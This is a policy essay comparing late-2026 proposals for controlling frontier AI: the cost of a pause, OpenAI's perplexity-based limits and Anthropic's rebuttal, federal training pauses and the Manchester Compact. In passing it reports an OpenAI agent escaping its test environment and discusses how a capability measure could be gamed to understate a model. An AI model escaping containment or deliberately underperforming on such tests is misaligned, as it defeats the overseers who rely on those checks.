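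**Anyone arguing for a pause also has to count the deaths caused by delaying AI's benefits.** About 60 million people die each year. If AI would lead to medicines that prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, a six-month delay would result in about 300,000 more deaths.

Any estimate of the deaths a pause would cause also has to count the lives it might save. Eight billion people are alive, so a six-month pause that led to about 300,000 deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 27,000. If AI would prevent a third of all deaths, the same pause would lead to ten million deaths and would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Both thresholds are low, but nobody can show that a given pause would meet them. If developers did not use the time to improve their safeguards, people would die because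 of the pause and it might save no one.

Governments could recover some of the time lost to AI controls by speeding up other regulation. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in America or Europe, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. If a country delayed frontier models by six months but shortened the drug process by a year, patients would get the new medicines six months sooner than under present rules.

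### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

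In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the current text. But OpenAI reports that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, so it has accepted at least one substantial restraint.

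OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next in a sentence, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers could use the measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The paper also includes OpenAI's own figures.

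Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss (the logarithm of perplexity) an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The proposed measure covers only the earlier stage, so a developer at the limit could make its model much more capable without changing its score.

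Kaplan's objections are convincing. Companies usually game a test by making a model look better than it is, but under a limit they would want it to look worse, which is easier. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people, because language models have long been better than people at predicting the next word. A perplexity limit may still improve on existing thresholds. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, since much of the progress in AI comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity combined with regular tests of finished models would be harder to evade than either alone.

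### Training pauses and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks for risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people), and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei wants to slow AI development, but calls stopping or pausing it as a whole infeasible and undesirable.

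Johnson describes two ways to control AI before danger is detected in Amodei's proposal. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or pause the training and release of new models until developers had matching safeguards. Amodei prefers training pauses because they give companies a reason to develop safer technology. A company can end a pause sooner by doing good safety work, whereas a fixed limit on computing power would apply however careful the company was.

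Amodei suggests that a new law could let CAISSI, the federal testing centre, decide when a pause is warranted. Congress would first have to give the centre far more money and staff. Political support is also uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

Anthropic has delayed its latest model by six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) calls this a training delay, but the passages that Johnson quotes are about the model's release and its use by employees. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones, which could slow development itself. If this added 14 days to a 90-day development cycle, the company would produce about 3.5 models a year instead of 4.1.

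Burnham's proposal is milder and, as announced, includes no licence, limit or pause. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

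| Proposal | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | Pre-emptive control if a law enforced them, voluntary for now | A model could reach the limit without anyone finding a specific danger |
| Federal training pauses | Trigger, if the law fixed the grounds for a pause in advance | CAISSI would act on evidence that safeguards were lacking |
| Speed limits on self-improvement | Pre-emptive control | They would apply before anything went wrong |
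| Limits on computing power for AI research | Pre-emptive control | They would apply to safe and unsafe work alike |
| Manchester Compact | Monitoring | Its specific duties are disclosure, incident reports and independent checks |

Training pauses could belong in a different row depending on whether officials must prove danger or developers must prove safety. Amodei's June essay leaves this open for releases. In one passage, the government may block a model if an assessment finds "unacceptable risks", which suggests that officials must show danger. In another, it should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that developers must show safety. If tests were inconclusive, a model would be released under the first wording and blocked under the second.

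### Light duties for all, heavier ones for a few

A government can apply different policies to different models. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) defend the EU's AI Act partly because it strictly regulates only high-risk systems. In the Act's regulatory sandboxes, officials can suspend a dangerous trial but do not fine firms that follow the agreed plan. But the Act classifies most systems by use, which works better for hiring software than for a frontier model that people can use for almost anything.

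Governments usually classify frontier models by computing power, which is a crude guide to danger. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell defend using it for light duties, because a mistake would at worst make a company do some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake would be expensive if it triggered a licensing requirement. A sensible law could therefore use computing power to decide who must report and be tested, and the test results to decide who faces restrictions.

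Suppose that developers produce 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and that a full test costs $1 million.

| Policy | Annual cost | Dangerous models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests for all models | $1 billion | 10 |
| Full tests for the 50 largest, which include eight of the dangerous ones | $50 million | 8 |
| The same, plus a $5,000 screening of every model that flags one more dangerous model and 20 harmless ones | $76 million | 9 |

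These figures are invented, but they show why it helps to require cheap screening from every developer as well as expensive full tests from a few. The screening would find some dangerous models below the threshold, and developers of these smaller models would face a full test only if the screening gave a reason for one.

The heavier duties could also depend on how easily a developer can reverse a release. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after receiving the government's letter, because the model ran on servers the company could control. For such a model, a government with good tests and the legal power to act could reasonably allow release and restrict it later. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so there is a much stronger case for requiring approval before a developer publishes those of a highly capable model. This requirement would still burden many researchers and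 small companies that depend on models they can download and modify, so the threshold should be high enough to exempt most of those models.
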